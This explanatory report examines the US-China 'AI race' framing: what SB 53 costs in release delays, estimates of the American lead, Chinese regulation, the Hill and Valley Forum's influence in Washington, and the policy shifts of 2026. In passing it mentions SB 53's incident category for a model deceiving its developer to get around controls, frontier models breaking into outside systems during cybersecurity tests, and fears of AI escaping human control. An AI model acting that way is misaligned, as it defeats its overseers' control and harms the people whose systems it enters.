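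Armstrong and colleagues did not consider a law that binds only one side, but their equations can be solved for that case. If a law holds one of the two teams in the first example at total safety, the rival does best with a safety level of about 0.82 and wins two times out of three. The overall chance of disaster falls from 50% to about 12%. If capabilities are public, though, the rival can overtake a regulated leader every time unless the lead is enormous. So a one-sided rule that strict could make the world safer and still make the regulated team lose the race, which is what supporters of the race framing fear. How much this matters for policy depends on how close real rules come to requiring total safety.

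Later models differ on whether safe development can last. In one simple game in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), only unsafe development is stable if its risk of disaster is below about 52%, and only safe development is stable if that risk is above about 92%. In between, either can persist, depending on what each side expects of the other. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes a "suicide region" in which countries race to deploy AGI before their rivals (the "preemption" of the title) even though they expect a net loss from doing so. It concludes that voluntary pauses are unlikely to work because they leave the incentives unchanged. That is a reason to prefer binding rules to promises, though a domestic law changes incentives only for domestic companies.

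### How large is the American lead?

Recent estimates of the gap between the leading American and Chinese models range from about three months to about ten. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated that the leading public American model had reached the same score 93 days earlier. The gap had been 64 days when Moonshot released the weights on November 4. It grows by a day each day until the next strong Chinese release, so any single figure depends on the date it was measured.

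Epoch AI, a research group, found an average gap of four months between the best open-weight and closed models since January 2026. In spring 2026, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) estimated that the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 was about eight months behind the leading American models. Part of the difference arises because CAISI included tests with private questions, which developers could not have trained their models on. *How far behind are open models?* found a gap of 8 to 10 months on private tests but only 4 to 6 months on public ones.

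American officials and AI executives had taken comfort in estimates that the US led China by six to 12 months, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026), but in July Kimi K3 beat the leading American models at one kind of coding. Its successor, K3.1 Pro, scored 55 in October on a widely used index of general ability, behind only Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at 58 (Willison, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, 2026). The weak results on cyber tasks suggest that a model can nearly match the leading models in general use and still trail well behind in areas that matter for security.

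All these figures compare models that the public can use. Raschka cautions that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, so the gap between the best systems inside American and Chinese companies could be quite different. Still, the premise that the lead is narrow looks sound, and a long enough delay could erase a three-month lead.

### What SB 53 could cost in days

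California's SB 53 is a good test of whether safety rules cause such a delay. A developer must publish its report on a new model "before, or concurrently with" releasing it, according to the text in AGORA, an archive of AI laws (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The report can be part of a system card, the document on testing and safety that leading developers already publish with their models. The legislature found that the major developers had already adopted safety frameworks voluntarily. For a company that already publishes system cards and has a safety framework, the law probably adds almost no delay.

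Suppose instead that a company starts from nothing and holds back its model for two weeks to finish the paperwork. That would be 15% of a 93-day lead, or about 6% of an eight-month one. The delay would affect release rather than development, because the duty applies when a company makes a model available to outsiders. Its own researchers could go on using the model and training the next one, so the company would be two weeks behind where it would have been, however many models it released. The law does not require work on the next model to stop while a report is prepared. If work did stop each time, the delays would add up, and four releases a year would put the company 56 days behind, more than half of the lead by the shortest estimate.

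The duty to report incidents is even less likely to slow developers down, because the law doesn't require them to stop training or withdraw the model while they write the report.

Developers may redact trade secrets and anything that would endanger cybersecurity or national security, as long as they describe and justify the redactions. This weakens the possible objection that publication helps Chinese competitors. A more serious worry is that the burden will grow. The legislature wrote that smaller companies' models might one day require further legislation, and from January 2027 a state agency must recommend each year whether to update the definitions of who is covered. Companies also have to deal with several states at once. These are reasons to watch what states do next, or to want one federal version of the same duties, but they don't show that the present law makes the country lose its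 lead.

The Trump administration has accepted a longer interruption than the two weeks imagined here. In 2026, federal export controls kept Anthropic's flagship models, Mythos and Fable, unavailable for 18 days, according to the advocacy group Economic Security Project. The Commerce Department lifted the controls after Anthropic agreed to work with the government on safety protocols and to report malicious activity.

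Complying with SB 53 costs little, partly because the law requires little. An analysis for a California Assembly committee called its approach "very light-touch." The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63* defended incident reporting by arguing that governments need to step in before incidents become catastrophes. Yet many near misses would go unreported, because three of the law's four kinds of critical incident involve harm that has already happened, usually death or injury. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, in a way that makes catastrophe materially more likely.

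Advocates can't use SB 53 to show that all safety rules impose little burden. A licensing system, or a power to suspend releases like the one in the FRONTIER Act, could delay a release by weeks or months. Supporters of such rules have to argue that the harm prevented justifies the delay.

### China's rules

While moderating the 2024 panel, Senator Cory Booker, a New Jersey Democrat, said that other countries were setting rules for AI and that "China doesn't have those rules." But China had regulated chatbots since August 2023. Its interim measures on generative AI require companies to complete a security assessment and register their algorithms before they offer the public a service that could influence public opinion. The measures also require lawful training data that doesn't infringe intellectual property, and output that upholds "core socialist values." Since September 2025, Chinese rules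 have also required labels on AI-generated content.

In one respect the Chinese measures are stricter than SB 53, which requires no approval before release. But they exempt research and systems that a company doesn't offer to the public, so they barely affect the early stages of development. They are also largely about political control. A developer can satisfy the censors and still release a model that helps with cyberattacks, such as K3. The claim that Chinese developers bear no comparable burden is therefore wrong about regulation in general, but closer to right about rules on catastrophic risk.

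That may change. China's economic planning agency said in November 2026 that the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, according to the Chinese news outlet ifeng. If those standards cover severe misuse and loss of control, and if officials enforce them, the premise will be much less true. But a government that wants its companies to catch up has a motive to enforce the standards gently.

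### Protecting the lead with chips

Many advocates say that a country worried about its lead should restrict what its rival can buy before it gives up its own precautions. Khosla agrees at least about restricting chips. According to Beltran, he answered "Absolutely" when asked in 2023 whether he supported the Biden administration's export controls.

Some evidence suggests that a shortage of computing power hurts Chinese developers. Krywko (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 and the rise of open-weight AI models*, reports that Moonshot stopped taking new subscriptions three days after unveiling Kimi K3 because demand had overwhelmed its computing capacity. Releasing the weights partly relieves the shortage by letting other organizations run the model on their own hardware. In November Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, raised the possibility that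 export controls and a crackdown on distillation could leave Chinese models up to nine months behind. If these measures widened the gap from three months to nine, the six-month gain would be about 13 times the two-week delay imagined for SB 53.

That is a forecast, and the record so far is mixed. After four years of controls, the best Chinese model is about three months behind on general tests, and nobody knows how far behind it would be without the controls. Controls increase the lead, but they may also increase enmity, and in the racing model the leader's safety depends on the ratio between the two.

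A supporter of the race framing can still ask why the country shouldn't combine chip controls with light regulation, since every extra day of lead is worth having. That is a fair question about rules that would cause long delays, but using it to reject a rule that would cause a delay of a few days at most means accepting that almost no reduction in risk would justify any delay.

### Anthropic in both camps

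Anthropic holds both positions. Its co-founder Jack Clark joined Ng and Alexandr Wang on the 2024 panel. The show notes to Moment of Zen's *US-China AI Race, with Anthropic, ScaleAI, & AI Fund Founders* (2025) describe the panelists as generally favoring minimal regulation. Clark said that "the greatest risk is us not using" AI, and that it would be "chronically stupid" to underestimate Chinese inventiveness. He said export controls had pushed Chinese researchers to find more efficient ways to train models. But he also called for a testing system, with additional regulation if problems persisted.

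On the same stage, Ng harshly criticized companies that had spent billions on models and then attacked open source on safety grounds. He said the supposed danger kept shifting, from AI takeover to biological weapons to cyberattacks. He didn't name Anthropic, but it fits the description because it sells closed models and warns about all three. It is reasonable to suspect such companies of self-interest, but that doesn't settle whether the dangers are real, and SB 53 puts its heaviest duties on large developers like Anthropic.

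Newcomer reported that at the 2025 Forum, leaders from OpenAI and Anthropic supported much of the America-first agenda without even "lip-service" to the safety concerns they had once prioritized. Those remarks poorly reflected Anthropic's policy positions. In August 2024, the company had told Governor Newsom that the benefits of SB 1047 probably outweighed its costs, and in September 2025 it endorsed SB 53. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in a January 2025 essay that DeepSeek's success made chip controls more important.

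Anthropic was absent from the 2026 Forum, and its absence "loom[ed] especially large," Angell (2026) wrote in *Silicon Valley and D.C. Are United on the Future of Tech*, an article for the business magazine Inc. The company was then fighting the Pentagon over military uses of Claude, though the timing alone doesn't explain its absence. It was still active in Washington, co-sponsoring another AI summit there the next day, held by Axios (2026). After the 18-day shutdown of its models, it described its new arrangement with the Commerce Department as a possible "template for effective global coordination," according to the Economic Security Project.

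## How far has the race framing spread in Washington, and what part did the Forum play?

At an Axios conference in Washington in September 2025, officials and executives agreed that the United States must win an AI race with China but disagreed about what winning required. Sriram Krishnan, a White House AI adviser, measured success by market share, a measure that favors selling American technology abroad. Dario Amodei of Anthropic said that selling advanced chips to China was "mortgaging our future as a country." Senator Ted Cruz put beating China ahead of regulating AI for safety. Navrina Singh, who runs the AI governance company Credo AI, said the American effort would falter if businesses and consumers didn't trust the country's safety framework. Axios' *Race with China divides AI leaders, policymakers* called the race "an all-purpose card" that could support almost any position.

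The race framing had spread much further than the case against safety rules. Biden's top officials held it too. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* recounts that Axios reporters found their background conversations with those officials always came back to China. Yet the same administration required developers to share safety test results. So the Forum could have influenced Washington by spreading the framing or by helping turn it into policy with fewer rules.

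### The 2024 plan and Helberg's government post

The best evidence that the Forum's circle worked for fewer rules is a Washington Post report from the day of the Forum's first public event. The Post reported that Jacob Helberg and his associates were preparing an order, for a future Trump presidency, that would dismantle the AI rules in Biden's 2023 executive order. The reporters relied on anonymous people familiar with the group's dealings, and Helberg declined to comment. According to the Daily Herald's version of the article, the group would instead push for government spending on AI grants and contracts, which could benefit many of the group's members.

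Responsible Statecraft reported that Trump told the event by video that he'd had a "very productive" meeting about AI with Helberg. In *Silicon Valley on the Hill...Companies Spending More on AI*, Newcomer and Renbarger (2024) wrote that much of the talk on stage seemed to be about AI policy under Trump. They understood the plan to be to use fear of China to roll back Biden's order and block regulation, while increasing funding for favored American companies. They counted twelve Republican and seven Democratic elected officials on stage.

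Trump revoked Biden's AI order on his first day back in office. Helberg "got exactly what he wanted," according to Revolving Door Project's *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026), a profile by a group that tracks corporate influence on government. But many other people also wanted the order revoked. The Washington Post's *Trump Allies Draft AI Order to Launch ‘Manhattan Projects’ for Defense* (2024) described a draft order that July and linked it to employees of the America First Policy Institute, a nonprofit led by former Trump officials. The draft called for an immediate review of "burdensome" regulations and for industry-led agencies to evaluate AI models. The Republican platform adopted that month promised to repeal Biden's order, so Trump could have done so without using anyone's draft.

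Helberg did become under secretary of state for economic affairs, but that doesn't prove the Forum was influential, because he had other routes to the post. Revolving Door Project lists his 2024 donations, including $1 million to a pro-Trump super PAC (a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums) and $844,600 to a joint fundraising committee. He also had an admirer in Kevin McCarthy, the former House speaker, who by Helberg's account displayed *The Wires of War* on his wall and passed it around among Republicans.

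McCarthy appointed Helberg to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a twelve-member body that advises Congress. In 2024, while Helberg was a member, the commission recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*). That recommendation put the race framing into an official report to Congress, and the Forum wasn't necessary for that to happen.

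In December 2025, Helberg launched Pax Silica at the State Department. It is an international effort to build supply chains for AI, and its planned fund is meant to invest $4 trillion in energy, minerals and semiconductors. The United States had pledged $250 million of that by August 2026. This work applies the race framing to foreign policy but has little to do with safety rules. Helberg has opposed such rules in an essay for a Palantir Foundation journal, where he supported preemption and criticized California's SB 1047.

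Helberg's 2025 boast that a counter-culture had become the mainstream implies that the Forum's circle changed minds in Washington. In an interview for Axios' *Why Hill and Valley is defense tech's "Rosetta Stone"* (2025), he described the Forum as a translator between Washington and Silicon Valley, which had distrusted each other. His co-founder Delian Asparouhov claimed less, saying that more start-ups were already turning toward national security work and "I feel like we helped embolden that trend."

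### A view older than the Forum

The race framing predates Helberg's first dinner by at least five years. Transformer traces it to 2017, when China published a plan to become a world leader in AI by 2030. That year Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in government funding to keep up. One of the officials later concluded that the claim was a sales pitch.

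Technology executives soon used the framing against regulation. Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate in 2018 that restricting innovation in areas such as facial recognition would make American companies fall behind Chinese ones. His hearing notes, photographed by the press, included a similar argument against breaking up Facebook: "break up strengthens Chinese companies." The Intercept (2019) reported that Palmer Luckey, a founder of Anduril, wanted an American AI program modeled on the nuclear arms race, and that Peter Thiel claimed Chinese spies had compromised Google's AI work.

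The federal government had also taken up the idea. In 2021 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, chaired by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, called for five times as much Pentagon spending on AI and tighter controls on chipmaking equipment. The Biden administration imposed broad export controls in October 2022, around the time of Helberg's first dinner.

Some of the people behind those controls were worried about AI safety. Jason Matheny, who served on Schmidt's commission and then in Biden's White House, had researched existential risk at Oxford. Open Philanthropy, a foundation concerned with global catastrophes, funded two of the research centers that shaped the policy. The foundation, now called Coefficient Giving, is Transformer's main funder, as the article discloses. AI safety advocates therefore helped spread the race framing, though they used it to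 argue for slowing China down rather than for leaving American developers unregulated.

In January 2023 the House voted 365 to 65 to create its committee on competition with China. The Forum's dinner for about 100 people a few months earlier can't explain a majority that large. But the committee and the Forum reinforced each other. The Forum's dinners became what the Post called a "quiet back channel" to Silicon Valley for lawmakers including Mike Gallagher, the committee's first chairman. Gallagher left Congress in 2024 to join Palantir, where Helberg was an adviser.

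Altman's congressional testimony is often cited as a sign of how much Washington changed. In May 2023 he asked senators for a federal agency to license and audit powerful models. Two years later he told them that winning would take "sensible regulation" that "does not slow us down" (Goldman, 2025, *Sam Altman urges lawmakers against regulations that could ‘slow down’ U.S.*). He hardly mentioned safety, which he had brought up dozens of times in 2023.

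The 2025 hearing took place shortly after that year's Forum, where OpenAI's Kevin Weil had spoken. But in March OpenAI had already sent the White House proposals for the AI Action Plan that mentioned China more than 30 times. Altman had also been warning officials about China since 2017, so he didn't learn the race framing from the Forum. The main change in his position was that he stopped asking for licenses. By then OpenAI had a large product business to protect, and the Senate was more interested in winning the race than in safety.

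Senators and witnesses were already talking about China in 2023. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), which analyzes the Senate's AI hearings of 2023 and 2024, quotes a warning against adopting "the Chinese model approach" to regulation. At the hearing where Altman proposed licensing, Christina Montgomery of IBM asked Congress to regulate specific uses of AI rather than the technology itself. Senator Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, suggested that AI built on American values could help stop the spread of the "Chinese system."

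The framing also reached Congress through the super PAC Leading the Future. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz launched it in August 2025, and it raised more than $100 million. It opposes policies that "enable China to gain global AI superiority." Marc Andreessen had no part in the 2024 Forum, but that year his firm paid for a website warning that SB 1047 would "let China take the lead on AI." Unlike the Forum, the super PAC can spend money to defeat a lawmaker. Chalfant (2026) noted in *Debatable* that it also backs Democrats, including five House candidates in one week of April 2026.

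### How to tell the explanations apart

If the Forum changed minds, lawmakers who attended should have moved toward its speakers' views afterward, and similar lawmakers who stayed away should have moved less. Researchers could test this by comparing guest lists with bills, votes and speeches from before and after each event. They would have to account for self-selection, because lawmakers who already see AI as a race are more likely to attend.

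The Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop the moratorium on state AI laws, so at most one senator who had spoken at the Forum voted to keep it. This suggests that speaking there did not commit lawmakers to the most sweeping form of deregulation. But the vote is weak evidence of what senators privately wanted, because even Cruz, who championed the moratorium, voted to drop it once it was clearly going to fail.

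If the order that Helberg's group drafted shared distinctive wording with the orders Trump signed in 2025, that would be strong evidence that the group influenced them. The Post's reporters credited the group with helping to draft the TikTok law, but nobody has published similar evidence for an AI measure. The White House science office led the writing of the AI Action Plan and drew on more than 10,000 public comments, according to a hearing document from the House Science Committee (2026). With that many contributors, a resemblance between the plan and speeches at the Forum is weak evidence that the Forum influenced the plan.

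The dates rule out the Forum as the source of the race framing. It more plausibly helped the framing spread by bringing together people who already agreed and making their view respectable. Helberg told The Washington Times (2024) that he knew of no other event that gathered so many elected officials and technology executives. This influence could be large, but no one can say how large without evidence from before and after the Forum.

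### What commentators make of it

Ryan Calo, the law professor who accused the group of self-interest, also told the Post that "doomsday-ing is good marketing." He thought the Cold War talk drew attention from duller needs, such as funding the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal laboratory that evaluates AI, which had leaks and mold. The Revolving Door Project reports that Helberg promised to sell his Palantir stock on taking office but kept his stakes in Founders Fund and Khosla Ventures, which invest in many AI companies.

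Helberg's comparison with Second World War arms makers is a fair answer to the charge that profit alone discredits a policy. But it is weak support for the case against regulation, because the federal government controlled wartime manufacturers' prices, materials and production.

Responsible Statecraft, a magazine that favors military restraint, described the 2024 Forum as a meeting of investors who wanted defense contracts and politicians happy to help. It concluded that a growing part of Silicon Valley wanted to free AI from "most if not all oversight." A year later, Nick Cleveland-Stout reported in the same magazine that attendees credited lobbyists with their success. General Catalyst and Sequoia Capital, two large venture firms, had registered lobbyists for the first time in 2024, and Andreessen Horowitz hired three lobbying firms after Trump's victory. Lobbyists and the Forum were pressing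 the same officials at the same time, so their effects are even harder to separate. Newcomer attributed more influence to the Forum's circle, writing that a "once-fringe" group now cheered an America-first consensus, held outsized power in Washington and led the push to beat China.

Scholars of the race framing focus more on how companies use it. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry's power, wrote in 2023 that the framing had grown from "a sporadic talking point" into an established position that companies used against antitrust and privacy laws as well as AI rules. The institute pointed out that China was meanwhile tightening antitrust enforcement against its own giants, Alibaba and Tencent. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025), a law professor in China, calls the resulting policy the "Regulation Sacrifice" and defines it as the belief that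 each extra month of speed adds more to national security than any reduction in risk from oversight.

*The Most Dangerous Fiction*, a 2025 paper by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), argues that the story of a contest between the United States and China for world dominance started out as "a fiction" and in important ways still is one. He finds that almost nobody outside the West describes AI this way, and in his view the real race to AGI is between companies based mostly in the United States. Transformer, drawing on later work he co-wrote, adds that China's main AI strategy doesn't mention AGI and concentrates on spreading AI through industry.

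This is a good objection to the claim that Beijing is racing toward AGI, but a weaker one to the claim that China is a close competitor, because Chinese companies can catch up whatever their government intends. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu AI and Alibaba have all said they are pursuing AGI.

### The consensus weakens in 2026

On May 21, 2026, Trump was due to sign an order letting companies submit their most advanced models to national security agencies for testing up to 90 days before release. He postponed it indefinitely while executives were still traveling to the ceremony. Kahn (2026) reported in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* that Elon Musk, Zuckerberg and David Sacks, who had left his White House post in March, had all called Trump to object. Sacks feared that voluntary testing would turn into licensing. Trump told reporters, "We're leading China,"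 and said he didn't want to get in the way of that.

The race framing had stopped even a voluntary scheme that Anthropic and OpenAI supported. But twelve days later, on June 2, Trump signed an order asking companies to submit models for a 30-day review. On June 12 his administration put export controls on Anthropic's newest models, and then pressed OpenAI to limit the release of its Sol model to about 20 approved partners.

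By late June, executives who had wanted the government to leave AI alone were asking for formal rules. According to The Next Web's *Silicon Valley backed Trump to kill AI regulation* (2026), which summarized reporting by Politico, one of them called the new arrangement "a de facto European-style licensing regime." Saif Khan, a Commerce Department adviser under Biden, blamed the administration's earlier dismissal of the risks, which had left it unprepared and without experts. The executives mainly wanted predictability, which even weak rules could provide, but they no longer saw the absence of federal rules as an advantage.

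In July some industry leaders asked for stronger measures. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic had broken into outside systems during cybersecurity tests, and Moonshot's Kimi K3 had shown how close Chinese open-weight models were to American ones. Amodei called for mandatory safety testing and tighter controls on chips and distillation. More than 1,200 employees of frontier AI companies asked Washington to build international tools for slowing development if AI began to escape human control. Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang argued instead for spreading AI widely, according to Axios' *AI's manifesto war*. Almost everyone still talked about competing with China, but they drew opposite conclusions about safety rules.

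Trump kept to the framing, declaring in September that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Yet *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China* (Thorbecke, 2026) described his government preparing to discuss AI safety with Beijing after a two-year halt. After Trump met Xi Jinping that month, the two countries set up a formal AI dialogue and an emergency channel for AI incidents. The leaders met again in Shenzhen in November, and Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America found no such promise in the written statements. These steps don't limit what either country may build, but they show that an administration committed to winning the race could also see a reason to cooperate with its rival.

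### What voters want

Most Americans say they would accept slower AI development in exchange for safety rules. In spring 2025 Gallup asked more than 3,000 adults whether the government should keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI develops more slowly, or develop AI as quickly as possible even if that means fewer rules. Eighty percent chose the rules and 9% chose speed. Gallup ran the survey with the Special Competitive Studies Project, which Schmidt founded to continue his commission's work on competing with China. Neither option mentioned China, and some people might choose differently if they thought slower development would let China take the lead.

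Republican voters also appear to support government oversight of AI. In a May 2026 poll by the Future of Life Institute, an AI safety group, 79% of them favored government safety tests before AI models are released, and 87% favored letting the government block models that threaten national security. The poll deserves some caution because an advocacy group conducted it and Kahn's report of it gives no sample size or exact wording. That same week, more than 60 Trump loyalists, including former Trump adviser Steve Bannon, urged the president to require testing and approval of powerful models.

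In the November midterms, Democrats won both houses of Congress. Candidates of both parties had campaigned on AI, but mostly on jobs, electricity bills and children's use of chatbots, according to the law firm WilmerHale. Transformer's post-election analysis found that AI decided few races. Industry-funded campaign groups still did poorly, while groups that support safety rules did well. Transformer judged strong AI legislation much more likely than before, though any bill would still need Trump's signature.
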